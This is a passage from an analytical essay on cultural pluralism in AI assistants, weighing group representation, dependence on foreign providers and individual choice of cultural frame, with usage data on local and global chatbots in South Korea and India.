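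| Model | Appropriateness before and after | Quiz score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 7B, an Arabic-centred model | 3.40 → 4.24 | 39.4% → 40.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese multilingual model | 3.89 → 4.01 | 57.6% → 58.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, without this training | 4.74 | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without this training | 4.87 | 73.7% |

Training made Jais's written answers look much more appropriate but barely improved its ability to pick out the right custom. The quiz covered combinations of country and topic that the training data left out, so the models couldn't pass by memorizing. Perhaps they learned to sound culturally careful more than they learned what people do in Oman. The use of GPT-4o, an American model, as the judge may also have contributed to the gap, though its scores correlated with human ones at above 0.60. Training on the Arabic part of CARE, an older dataset of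 human judgments, improved Jais more on the Arabic quiz, raising its score to 45.6%.

Large commercial models did better on both measures than the small trained ones, even without this training. For an Arab user today, a big foreign model is probably the better guide to local manners, at least when the question names the country. That leaves open which manners the model should assume when the question names no country, the case where supporters of group representation most want a guarantee.

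### Who speaks for a group

ARABPREF also illustrates the main difficulty with this view, which is establishing what a cultural group prefers. Liang and colleagues took its preferences from travel blogs, embassies' advice to travellers and an existing database called CultureBank. Google's Gemini then rewrote the material as pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour. Forty annotators, two or three for each country, checked the test data and rejected about 15% of the English candidates. The researchers describe these checks only for the test data, so the training pairs may contain a similar share of mistakes. For Egypt, two or three people checked preferences attributed to a population of over 100 million, who may not agree with one another.

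The question of who speaks for a culture gets harder when the speaker is a state, as it would be if the United Arab Emirates' chatbot followed the monarchy's political line. Democratic governments also have to choose which parts of a culture to represent. Ramakrishnan wants Indian models to reflect "India's own philosophical traditions", and someone at a publicly funded laboratory will have to decide which traditions to include.

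A national model can also marginalize smaller groups within the country, as global models marginalize the country itself. The Ho are an Indigenous people of eastern India. Chameli, a Ho community worker, told Shaastra that her language is at risk of being erased because young people find Hindi and Santhali easier to use digitally. An excellent Hindi assistant might speed up that loss. Latam-GPT also struggles to represent Indigenous peoples and migrants, and CENIA's general manager told Brookings that representing the region's full diversity will probably take "at least a decade".

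Kymlicka's work contains a reply, because he defends external protections, which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, but not internal restrictions, which a group uses to control its own members. Guaranteeing that a model will answer Kazakh speakers in good Kazakh, with Kazakh examples, is an external protection, while a rule that stops a Kazakh woman from getting advice her elders would dislike is an internal restriction. Requiring a chatbot to follow the monarchy's line is also an internal restriction, however the state describes it.

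Young replies that groups should organize and speak for themselves. Some Indian data projects try to do this in practice. Project Vaani, at the Indian Institute of Science, collects speech by district and avoids asking people to name their language, partly because speakers of a small language such as Angika may say they speak the more prestigious Maithili. The data company Karya ran workshops to learn what bias meant to the communities it worked with before testing its data for gender bias. Both approaches reach people whom a ministry might overlook. But where a government restricts independent organizations, developers may be able to consult only the people it approves.

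Supporters can also argue that a global model already reflects particular people's views, since its default answers depend on which contractors the company hired and what guidelines it gave them. A published list of groups and weights would at least let people see and dispute the choice of whom to represent.

### Whether sovereign AI reduces dependence

The argument from dependence faces a more practical difficulty. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford brief (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), argues that buying "sovereign" AI often ties a country more closely to American companies. The researchers found that the chipmaker Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries. A country that builds on Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to a rival's. OpenAI's government partners can adapt its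 models but can't inspect or change the underlying technology. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which the researchers read as an admission that American law still applies to those services.

Smaller, local suppliers also depend on foreign technology. Every company that Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed, apart from the American giants, relied on foreign chips, cloud services or models. Latam-GPT is built on Meta's Llama 3. On the day Raghavan warned of a digital colony, Sarvam announced a service that gives developers access to foreign models alongside its own.

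The brief reviews companies' public announcements, so its claim about deeper dependence is a reasoned judgment rather than a measurement. But the claim runs against the interests of some of the institute's funders, who include Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

One reply is that some kinds of dependence are much worse than others. An export order can block future chip sales, but it can't easily stop a country from using a model it has already downloaded and runs on its own machines. Meinhardt and colleagues themselves recommend open models for this reason, and suggest that governments manage their dependence instead of trying to end it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a summary of a June 2026 workshop, likewise concludes that the demand for sovereignty comes mainly from a desire to manage dependence. On this view, a government gains by having several suppliers even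 if all of them are foreign. A fallback also needn't be expensive, since Ting told Gordon that Votee had trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000 and that governments don't need the most powerful systems.

Sashikumaar Ganesan, founder of the Indian company ZenteiQ, warned in Shaastra that the makers of open models may stop sharing them once they have collected enough data and feedback. A country could keep the copy it had, but that copy would fall further behind newer models each year. The copy would also keep the assumptions of whoever trained it, because further training on local text doesn't fully replace what a model learned before.

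Another reply is that a model can represent a country's preferences without the country controlling it. OpenAI or Google could train on country-specific preferences without building data centres in those countries, and smaller groups might get better answers sooner that way than from a national model. Anyone who makes this reply has to give up the argument from dependence, because the US government could still order the company to turn the model off.

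## The case for letting each person choose a cultural frame

A model that gave each country the answers most of its people prefer would still be wrong for many people in every country. Suppose the woman planning her wedding is a Tamil doctor from Chennai who lives in Toronto and is marrying a Ghanaian Methodist. A model trained on pooled ratings will answer based on what most raters assumed about weddings. A model that represents cultural groups would first have to assign her to a group. Supporters of individual choice would let her pick the cultural frame herself. She might want Tamil customs for the ceremony and Canadian ones for the guest list, or no Tamil customs at all.

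Her surname, language and location would be the same in each case, so the model can't tell from them what she wants. Even if it guessed well, supporters of this view would say the decision belongs to her.

### Belonging to several cultures

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defends the main premise in *Identity and Violence* (2006), arguing that everyone belongs to many groups at once. Appiah (2008), in *Sen's Identities*, quotes the list Sen gives for himself, which includes being an Asian, a Bengali with Bangladeshi ancestry, an American or British resident, an economist and a feminist. In an interview in Malik's *Illusions of Identity* (2014), Sen adds that each person has to decide how much each group matters in a particular context. A profile that recorded only "Indian" would therefore be inadequate for him, since he presumably wants an economist's answer to a question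 about trade. He calls the freedom "to preserve or to change our priorities" cultural liberty. A bride who decides for herself to have everything done her grandmother's way is also exercising it.

Sen's argument counts against having leaders speak for a group. In Prospect's *Identity and Violence*, he asks why a British citizen who happens to be Muslim should need clerics to communicate with the prime minister. One could ask the same about a Muslim user and her chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) notes that leaders may also overstate how far their group agrees, to present a united front. Sen calls a society of separate, sealed cultures "plural monoculturalism". His example, reprinted in Butterflies and Wheels' *Secluded Boxes*, is a girl from a conservative immigrant family who wants to date an English boy. The date would mix the two cultures, and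 her family keeps them separate if it forbids the date in the name of its own culture.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron goes further and doubts that people need a culture of their own. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he warns that communities "do not come ready-packaged". He describes someone much like himself, who came to California from New Zealand by way of Oxford and Edinburgh, eats Chinese food and listens to a Maori diva sing Verdi on Japanese equipment. Waldron argues that if a person can live well like that, nobody needs to be immersed in a single culture to live well. He thinks people do need cultural materials, but that these can come from anywhere.

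Kymlicka replies, according to the encyclopedia, that options may come from many places but mean something to us only once they enter a shared social life, conducted in a shared language. This reply has some force against letting users choose a cultural frame, because they can choose only from frames that somebody has built. A Ho speaker can't pick a Ho frame if no one has recorded how Ho families arrange weddings. So individual choice depends on the kind of work that supporters of group representation want to fund, such as collecting speech by district or preferences by country.

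In *What is Cosmopolitan?*, Waldron (2000) withdrew his earlier suggestion that a person who stays immersed in one culture can't be cosmopolitan. A Guatemalan may regard the Catholic Church as among the most important parts of her culture precisely because she shares it with Poles and Filipinos. What sets Guatemala apart might interest tourists more than it interests her. Someone writing a "Guatemalan" setting could miss this, because filling answers with whatever is unusual about Guatemala is an easy way to make them look Guatemalan. Sarvam-M did something similar when told that its user was Indian, and its prose was touristy.

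Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who grew up in Kumasi, Ghana, starts from the principle that individuals matter morally and that "peoples" matter only through them. In *The Case for Contamination*, Appiah (2006) considers whether outsiders should stop baseball caps from reaching Vietnam so that the Zao will keep wearing their red headdresses. "Why not ask the Zao?" he writes. He also doubts that there is a pure culture to protect. Ghana's kente cloth, which people now treat as traditional, was always woven from imported silk.

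Appiah would reject Taylor's aim of ensuring that future generations still want the culture. In the villages around Kumasi, young people are leaving the family farms, and older people are sad about it. Appiah sympathizes, but says that nobody may force the children to stay. He admits that liberty and diversity can conflict, and he chooses liberty. He also takes seriously the preservationists' complaint that some people would wear traditional silk if they could afford it. The AI equivalent is a Burmese speaker who accepts American answers because the Burmese ones are bad. She hasn't really chosen the American frame, and a setting for choosing a frame wouldn't help her until the Burmese answers improved.

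Appiah's chapter on Sen also helps explain what is wrong with a model that assigns people a culture. Someone's Polish ancestry is a fact about him, but Appiah argues that seeing him as having a Polish identity also means thinking he ought to do certain things because he is Polish. When an assistant assumes that someone with a Polish surname will want a church wedding, it moves from the fact to the norm without asking him.

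But Appiah thinks Sen relies too much on reasoning. Sen treats identities as sources of reasons that people can weigh, and Appiah objects that this leaves out the non-rational ways identities move people. Waldron similarly observes that people mostly marry, dance and worship without thinking of it as their culture. If Appiah and Waldron are right, a menu of cultural frames suits people who think a lot about identity better than it suits most users.

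### The kind of pluralism a frame setting needs

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) supplied the usual technical terms for three ways a model can handle questions on which reasonable people disagree. For example, a man might ask whether his widowed mother should move in with him or into a care home.

Under Overton pluralism, the model gives the man all the reasonable answers, so he would read both the case for taking his mother in and the case for the care home. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to a question x, the model's output M(x) should equal W(x). The model can list the answers or combine them in one reply.

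Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a perspective someone specifies. If the man says that in his family children look after their parents at home, the model helps him plan the move.

Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers match the split of opinion in some target population. If 70% of that population would take the mother in, the model recommends it 70% of the time. This is useful for predicting survey results, but it gives a man deciding about his own mother advice that depends on chance. Ordinary preference training doesn't produce this match, because it overrepresents the majority view.

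A setting that lets users choose a cultural frame needs steerable pluralism. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates steerable pluralism with "user sovereignty", but users have that sovereignty only if they do the steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats both cultural adaptation and personalization as steering. A ministry could keep a model in the national frame with the same technique a citizen would use to leave that frame. The case for individual choice therefore needs a rule about who may steer, which better steering techniques can't provide.

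It also needs a suitable test of success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers state whose judgments define a good answer: those of the whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. None of these quite fits a frame chosen by one person. The bride may ask for Tamil customs and mean her grandmother's, which most Tamils might find old-fashioned. An evaluation based on average Tamil opinion would then give the model a lower score for following her request.

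Faithful steering also means more than producing the expected answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) measured how closely models followed organizations' own ways of making decisions. In one domain, models with very different scores on this measure were about equally accurate in their final decisions. A model might likewise pass a quiz on which "Tamil" goes with silk saris and banana leaves, but still answer as if the couple will decide everything without their parents. The bride would find out only when she asked a question the quiz hadn't covered.

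### What developers fix and what users can change

OpenAI and Anthropic both set a few fixed limits on a model's behaviour and let developers and users adjust much of the rest. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer (here, a business that builds an app on the model), then the user's. Each rule has a level of authority that determines who can override it. Helping a user make a bomb is prohibited by a fixed limit, but the policy against abuse is a default that users can override, so the model should generally agree to insult a user who asks for it for fun. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that users and developers can override most of the Model Spec.

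A request for a cultural frame seems to be an ordinary user instruction. It would override OpenAI's defaults but not the hard rules, and the developer's instructions could override it. So if a phone company built an assistant with a fixed national frame, its subscribers might be unable to change it. Some supporters of group representation would welcome that, but a supporter of individual choice should want the user to make the final decision about the frame.

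Anthropic's new constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, includes a small number of hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic otherwise prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgment, though it concedes that fixed rules can make behaviour more predictable and easier to test. Van Riel's guide for engineers, *Claude's New Constitution*, lists tone, length and the range of subjects among the defaults that businesses can adjust. Those parts of a cultural frame are easy to change, but it is harder to predict how far a model that relies on judgment would accept a frame in which a daughter needs her father's permission to travel. A user would have to test this, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* states that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

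For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its rules, the Model Spec. Participants largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of those they disagreed with. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement and participants from more than 50 countries. If there were only slightly more than 1,000 participants, that is about 20 per country on average. A survey of this size can improve shared rules, but it can't show what people in one country want, let alone what one person wants. It serves the user-preference view, and a supporter of individual choice can welcome it as a way to set defaults that each user may then change.

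### The same 1,000 users under each target

An example shows how much the choice of target can matter. Of 1,000 users, 900 live in country A, where 70% prefer answer X, and 100 live in country B, where 80% prefer answer Y. Users are satisfied if they get the answer they prefer, and anyone who sets a frame gets their preferred answer.

A model that gives everyone the most popular answer, X, satisfies the 650 people who prefer it (630 in A and 20 in B). Only one in five people in Country B is satisfied.

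The max-min rule from the previous section protects the worst-off group. Suppose the model has no information about which country a user is in, and gives X with probability q and Y otherwise. The satisfied share is then 0.3 + 0.4q in country A and 0.8 − 0.6q in country B. Raising q helps A and hurts B, so the lower of the two shares is highest where they are equal, at q = 0.5, which satisfies half the people in each country. If the model has the user's country, it can give X in A and Y in B, which is better for both.

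| How the model answers | Satisfied in A (of 900) | Satisfied in B (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X for everyone | 630 | 20 | 650 |
| Max-min, country unknown | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| X in A, Y in B | 630 | 80 | 710 |
| By country, and a random 10% set their own frame | 657 | 82 | 739 |
| Everyone sets their own frame | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Answering by country satisfies 60 more people than the pooled answer, all of them in B. It still fails 290 people, and 270 of those live in A, the country that dominates the ratings. Giving everyone X also fails those 270. The max-min mixture would satisfy half of them, but it would fail half of everyone else. The 270 are a minority both in the pool and in their own country, but there are nearly three times as many of them as people in country B.

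The gain from a setting depends on who uses it. If a random 100 people set a frame, only 29 more people are satisfied, for a total of 739, because the other 71 would have liked the default anyway. If all 100 came from the 290 people whom the default fails, the total would be 810. People who dislike an answer have more reason to change it, so 739 may be too low for a setting that 10% of people use. But the example assumes that the model follows a frame perfectly. If people who set one got the answer they wanted only 71% of the time, a random 10% would gain nothing on average over the default. The total of 1,000 in the last row follows directly from the assumptions.

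### The default that remains

One objection is that somebody still has to choose a default frame for people who never set their own. In the example, when 10% set a frame, the other 900 people get the default. Individual choice therefore can't replace the other two targets, because one of them is still needed to pick the default.

I think supporters should mostly concede this.

 

Supporters can still argue that an adjustable default does less harm than a fixed one, because the people it suits worst can change it. But this helps only people who notice that the default suits them badly, and someone whose preferences have adapted to it will see no reason to change it.

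The view also conflicts with the default that does best in the example, answering by country, because that default assigns people a frame from their location. If everyone starts from the pooled answer instead, about 17% of users have to set a frame before the total reaches 710, which answering by country achieves without anyone setting one. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to guess a frame that the user can see and change. For example, it could say that it is assuming a wedding in Canada and ask whether that is right.

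Another possible default, on questions where cultures differ, is an Overton answer, which presents the range of reasonable views. The model would give a single answer only to people who have chosen a frame. Such a model is becoming easier to build. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several community-specific ones and needed another model to merge their answers, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives. The developer still has to decide which views count as reasonable, so this default isn't neutral either. It would also be tiresome if it applied to every question, including simple practical ones such as how long to boil an egg.

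### Whether a chosen frame closes off other views

A person who picks a cultural frame and never leaves it may stop encountering other ways of thinking. This is an awkward objection for a view that rests on free choice because, as *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* argues, citing Waldron, people can fully evaluate their own values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures.

One of Appiah's examples shows what a person might lose by choosing a cultural frame. Sipho, a student in South Africa who called himself a "very, very strong Zulu man", watched the American soap opera *Days of Our Lives*. He decided that he should be able to talk to his father as a friend, but that Zulus shouldn't copy the American habit of sending old people to homes. Appiah uses the story to show that people aren't duped by a foreign culture but choose what to take from it. But nobody had filtered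 the programme for Sipho. If he had asked an assistant set to a strict Zulu frame how to get on with his father, it might never have suggested friendship.

The risk is smaller if the frame applies to one conversation at a time, as it does when a user types an instruction. The model can also show disagreement within a frame. For example, an answer in a Zulu frame would include the Zulu fathers who do talk to their sons as friends. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* identifies this kind of answer, an Overton answer for a particular group, as an opportunity for research. Altman similarly told Carlson that he wanted the AI to respect a user's view while perhaps suggesting another way to think about it. Some users will find even such suggestions intrusive, and a defender of individual choice would have to let them turn the suggestions off.

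Who controls the setting matters more. Sen's girl from a conservative family gains nothing from cultural frames if her guardians choose hers. On a shared family phone, the assistant would answer her questions about the English boy in the frame her father had picked, unless she knew how to change it and he didn't check.

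## Who uses local assistants in South Korea and India

Supporters of user preference point out that people in most countries chose the same few assistants. Supporters of group representation reply that most of those people never had a good local assistant to choose. The dispute would be easier to settle if people could choose between a capable local assistant and a global one. South Korea and India come fairly close to this, because both have serious AI companies of their own and neither blocks ChatGPT.

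So far, many more people in both countries use ChatGPT than any domestic chatbot. But some popular Korean services run on American models, and India's best-known AI company works mainly through businesses and public services, which chatbot statistics don't cover.

### ChatGPT and its Korean rivals

In April 2026, 23.45 million people in South Korea, nearly one in two, used the ChatGPT app. The estimate comes from the app tracker WiseApp, as Jo reports in *"One in Two People Use It"... Claude Rises Fast Amid ChatGPT's Dominance* (2026). Four more American services came next. Google's Gemini had 8.45 million users, Anthropic's Claude 2.41 million, Perplexity 1.65 million and Grok 1.51 million. The leading Korean assistant, A. (pronounced "A-dot"), from the phone company SK Telecom, had 1.25 million, about one-nineteenth as many as ChatGPT. Wrtn, from a Korean startup of the same name, had 930,000.

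ChatGPT already had about 17.5 million users in April 2025, based on WiseApp's figure of 34% growth over the following year. Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Users Surpass 20 Million* gives 20.31 million for August 2025. Gemini and Claude grew much faster, from roughly 750,000 and 190,000 users in April 2025. So millions of Koreans were willing to try another assistant, and they tried another American one. Habit alone can't explain why the Korean assistants stayed small, because Gemini and Claude grew even though people were already used to ChatGPT.

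Koreans don't avoid domestic services in general. For a science ministry survey, 2,500 adults described which platforms they had used from October to December 2025. Kim (2026), in *ChatGPT is the AI most used by Koreans*, gives the leader in each category:

| Kind of service | Leading platform | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging | KakaoTalk (Korean) | 92.5% |
| Second-hand trading | Danggeun Market (Korean) | 88.3% |
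| Video | YouTube (American) | 78.0% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT (American) | 68.1% |
| Search | Naver (Korean) | 67.5% |
| Maps | Naver Map (Korean) | 50.7% |
| Social networking | Instagram (American) | 35.9% |

Google has competed with Naver in Korea for many years and still comes second in search. The ministry found that in most categories people preferred whatever was familiar and easy to use, and the familiar service is Naver in search but ChatGPT in generative AI. Naver's lead therefore may not mean that Koreans would use a Korean assistant if it were good enough. KakaoTalk also has an advantage that no chatbot has, because people need the messaging app their friends use.

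### Why the trackers disagree

Korean usage figures from different trackers vary moderately for ChatGPT and enormously for Gemini. The lower figures below come from the data firm IGAWorks. Korea JoongAng Daily's *ChatGPT's iron grip in Korea loosens as Gemini quickly gains ground* reports them along with a survey of 1,600 adults by the research firm Consumer Insights.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | ChatGPT users per Gemini user |
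|---|---|---|---|
| IGAWorks, monthly users, early 2026 | 15.29 million | 123,647 | 124 |
| WiseApp, monthly app users, April 2026 | 23.45 million | 8.45 million | 2.8 |
| Survey, main assistant, early 2026 | 60% | 25% | 2.4 |

Rapid growth between January and April can't explain the gap. If only 123,647 of South Korea's 52 million people used Gemini, a survey of 1,600 people should have included about four of them, but Consumer Insights found at least 300 who used it as their main assistant. Korea JoongAng Daily also reports that 458,901 accounts downloaded the Gemini app in the same month, nearly four times as many as IGAWorks counted using it.

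The trackers' figures for Gemini most likely differ because much of Gemini on Android phones runs inside Google's general search app, and people can open it by holding down a button. A tracker that counts only openings of the separate Gemini app would miss these uses. ChatGPT isn't built into most phones this way, which would explain why the trackers' figures for it are closer. WiseApp's figure for Gemini is therefore more believable, though it may include people who opened Gemini by accident.

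A similar problem affects SK Telecom's A., which has more than 10 million monthly users according to *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026). That figure is SK Telecom's own count and is at least eight times WiseApp's. A. has included phone functions and a streaming service as well as a chatbot, so a subscriber could open it every day without using the chatbot. The chatbot has also run on foreign models, so even if all 10 million people used it, that would be evidence of demand for a Korean product, not for a Korean model.

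Wrtn's user count depends on which of its services are included. Asia Business Daily gave an estimate of more than 7 million monthly users across all of Wrtn's websites and apps in 2025. Nearly 2 million of them used Crack, a separate service for chatting with fictional characters. WiseApp's figure of 930,000 is from spring 2026 and covers only the app called Wrtn. Because the two figures cover different services, comparing them can't establish whether Wrtn lost users in between.

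None of these counts include Naver's AI Briefing, the AI-written summaries that appear above some of its search results. People see them when they search, without choosing an assistant. Asia Business Daily reported that Naver aimed to show them for up to 20% of searches by the end of 2025. About two thirds of Koreans search mainly with Naver, so the summaries may well have more readers than any Korean chatbot has users.

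### Korean products on American models

Wrtn localizes its product without training a model. OpenAI's *With GPT‑5, Wrtn builds lifestyle AI for millions in Korea* (2025) describes the method. A small OpenAI model sorts each message by what the user wants and passes it on. In 2025, more demanding tasks, such as tutoring or counselling, went to the larger GPT-4.1. Wrtn gave the model notes about the user and a persona before it answered. Wrtn also tuned the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is, so that replies would sound more human.

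Much of the improvement in Wrtn's Korean came from OpenAI's newer models. GPT-3's replies read like machine translations from English. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 began to handle slang, humour and new internet expressions. Amp Park, who leads Wrtn's AI work, said most Koreans no longer noticed anything unnatural. Wrtn adopted GPT-5 on the day of its release and had 8% more daily users within a week. Both companies had reason to advertise that result, and Wrtn was also offering GPT-5 for free, which may have attracted people regardless of how good its Korean was.

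In the first half of 2025, Wrtn's users spent more time per person on it than ChatGPT's users spent on ChatGPT, according to Asia Business Daily. Time spent isn't a good measure of quality, since getting a clear answer may take a minute while a chat with a fictional character can last all evening. But the difference suggests that Wrtn offered something people weren't getting from ChatGPT, even though both used OpenAI's models.

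OpenAI has also localized ChatGPT itself, with Kakao, which owns KakaoTalk. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Kakao*, people can open ChatGPT with a button in KakaoTalk's chat tab. ChatGPT can search Kakao Map for a café near Hapjeong station, suggest a housewarming present from Kakao's gift shop, find an album on the music service Melon, or help with a booking. The user can then post the answer in a group chat. The service works only in Korea and uses OpenAI's models.

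This makes it harder to describe the Korean market as a contest between local and global assistants. Someone who uses ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk to find a restaurant is using a global model in a localized product. WiseApp's count of ChatGPT users may not include them, because they never opened the ChatGPT app.

The newest success is Pickle, an AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions. A Korean startup based in Silicon Valley launched it in October 2026. Nam reports that it had more than 400,000 monthly users after just over 40 days, and that on November 29 it ranked first among free apps in Apple's Korean store. It books restaurants, arranges transport and calls customer service lines for users. Nam attributes much of its popularity to the phone calls, which let it deal with businesses that have no suitable website. According to Nam, the startup hasn't named the model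 Pickle uses, so its growth isn't evidence for or against Korean models.

Pickle's early growth is impressive for a new company but small compared with ChatGPT's numbers, and many people install a much-discussed app and then stop using it. Pickle also depends on other companies' cooperation, and some Korean service providers have already restricted AI agents over concerns about personal data, identity checks and responsibility for agents' mistakes.

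### South Korea's free national assistant

The South Korean government's "AI for All" programme could give Korean models their first large consumer audience. In July 2026 the science ministry invited companies to bid for the programme, which runs until 2030. The terms called for a chatbot that everyone could use free and without limit, an agent that finds public benefits and files the applications, and at least 50% use of domestic models (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*).

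The science ministry will launch the services on December 15, 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). The three groups of companies building them were still making final checks on December 2, so nobody yet knows how many people will use them.

- **SK Telecom** will turn A. into A.ll, an agent that makes phone calls for the user. It will drop the foreign-model chatbot and the streaming service.
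- **KT**, another phone company, is preparing EeumCube, which will guide people through public services. KT also plans links to the web portal Daum, the fashion site Musinsa and the property site Zigbang.
- **Kakao**'s trademark filing for its agent, Dr. TalkTalk, covers financial advice, help with tax returns and bill payments. Kakao is thus building a service on domestic models after having put ChatGPT into its messenger.

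Computing power may limit what the companies can offer. Nam reports that the government is supplying the equivalent of 512 Nvidia B200 chips, about one for every 100,000 residents. If a tenth of the population used the services, each chip would serve about 10,000 people, whose use would not be capped. The government plans to add more chips, and the companies may have their own.

Any usage figures that appear will need careful interpretation. SK Telecom could announce 10 million users of A.ll in its first month because A. already had them. People who use KT's agent to claim a housing benefit may value its connection to government systems and have no opinion about the model. A low figure would also be ambiguous, since it could reflect weak models, slow service or a badly run launch. A more informative measure would be whether people who have both ChatGPT and a national assistant start taking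 their ordinary questions to the national one and still do so after several months.

### Global assistants in India

The gap is wider in India. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users there in May 2026, up from 297 million in December. It estimates that Gemini had 229 million, and that Claude grew from 13.3 million to 72.3 million over the same period (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*). Some of this use comes from free subscriptions bundled with phone plans.

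These estimates are probably rougher than they look. Sensor Tower's review of India's mobile market in the first quarter of 2026 put ChatGPT's total downloads there at over 300 million. Some of those people must have deleted the app or changed phones, so a count of 330 million monthly users must include many who use the website. Claude's count must also include many website users, because it gained 59 million monthly users between December and May but had only 8.5 million downloads from April to June.

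According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models*, Sam Altman said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India. Sensor Tower's monthly estimate is about three times as high. Monthly counts are always higher than weekly ones, but a gap this large means that either most Indian users open ChatGPT less than once a week or Sensor Tower's estimate is too high. No plausible correction would change the ranking, because Indian assistants have far fewer than 100 million users.

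Few Indian ChatGPT users pay for it. Indians spent about 112.8 crore rupees on ChatGPT from April to June (a crore is 10 million), or roughly 3.40 rupees for each monthly user. They spent 62.2 crore on Claude. Since nearly everyone already gets ChatGPT for free, an Indian company can't easily win users by charging less. It would have to offer something better or something ChatGPT doesn't do.

### Sarvam's own app

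Sarvam AI's chat app, Indus, is a more direct test of a localized model than anything Korea has yet offered consumers. It launched in February 2026, running on Sarvam 105B. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained this model from scratch, entirely in India, on computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission. The Indian writing experiment used Sarvam-M, a much smaller model that Sarvam built from a French one, so its results don't show how well Indus handles Indian customs.

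Indus works in 22 Indian languages, and people can switch languages mid-conversation or speak instead of typing. In launch week, *Indus by Sarvam*, a page on the app tracker AppGoblin, estimated that 10,800 people had installed the Android version. By early March, the estimate had risen to 91,200 installs and 50,800 monthly users. ChatGPT had several thousand times as many.

The comparison is weak evidence of what Indians prefer. Sarvam opened Indus as a limited trial and put some people on a waiting list because it lacked computing power, so not everyone who wanted the app could use it. The estimates also cover only Android phones and the app's first few weeks, so they don't show how many people use Indus now. They may not be direct observations either, because AppGoblin gave identical numbers for installs and monthly users in the launch week and may have calculated one from the other.

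Indus also may not have been as capable as its rivals. Outlook Business noted at the launch that Sarvam's model was smaller than those behind the global chat apps. By August, the magazine Business Today was blunter in an article titled *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian. It Is Also the Weakest* (2026). It counted 257 models on sale worldwide, two of them Indian, and found that American and Chinese models did almost all of India's AI work. A user who tried Indus and went back to ChatGPT might have wanted an Indian assistant but not a weaker one. Unlike usage figures, blind tests in Indian languages can help separate these motives.

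### Sarvam behind the counter

Sarvam reaches many more people when another organization picks it for them. In July it said its systems handled more than 2 million conversations a day, along with 10 million requests from other companies' software. The table compares some of these uses with Indus. The figures for Maharashtra come from Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work*, and those for the other organizations come from Dhruvaraj.

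| Where people meet Sarvam's AI | Scale | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice services for Aadhaar, the national identity system | 10 languages | A public authority |
| Conversational agents at the insurer SBI Life | 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors, once in place | The insurer |
| Speech transcription | Over 500,000 hours of audio a month | Businesses and public bodies |
| Indus for civil servants in Maharashtra | 2,500 officials | The state government |
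| The Indus app on Android, early March | 50,800 monthly users | The users |

The agents at SBI Life could serve 80 million customers, but many of those customers may never speak to an agent. If even 1% did so in a month, they would outnumber the early users of the Indus app by about 16 to 1.

Voice is probably a local company's best chance to offer something ChatGPT doesn't. India's Press Information Bureau describes a Sarvam model that recognizes speech in all 22 of the country's officially listed languages. It can handle the low sound quality of an ordinary phone call and sentences that mix languages. A farmer who wants to correct an Aadhaar record can therefore call and explain the problem in a mix of Marathi and Hindi, without typing or owning a smartphone. Like the Kenyan mothers who text UlizaMama, the farmer wouldn't appear in a count of chatbot users.

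These contracts are evidence of what institutions want. An insurer may choose Sarvam because it is cheap, because it keeps customers' data in India or because it understands their speech. Customers who find the agent useless can complain or hang up, which gives them some influence. But they can't replace it with ChatGPT, and few would switch insurers over it.

The Indian government may soon increase the number of people whose employers choose their AI model for them. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that it may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritize Indian models and avoid the most advanced foreign ones. That would help Sarvam's revenue and might well be sensible for security. It would also make Indian usage figures weaker evidence of preference, because they would count engineers who had to use an Indian model along with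 those who liked it.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In November 2026 Sarvam began selling Indian developers access to AI models through Token Factory, a service that runs the models on computers in India and charges by the token. The catalogue includes Sarvam 105B, Google's Gemma and open Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). Developers can switch models by changing the model's name in a request.

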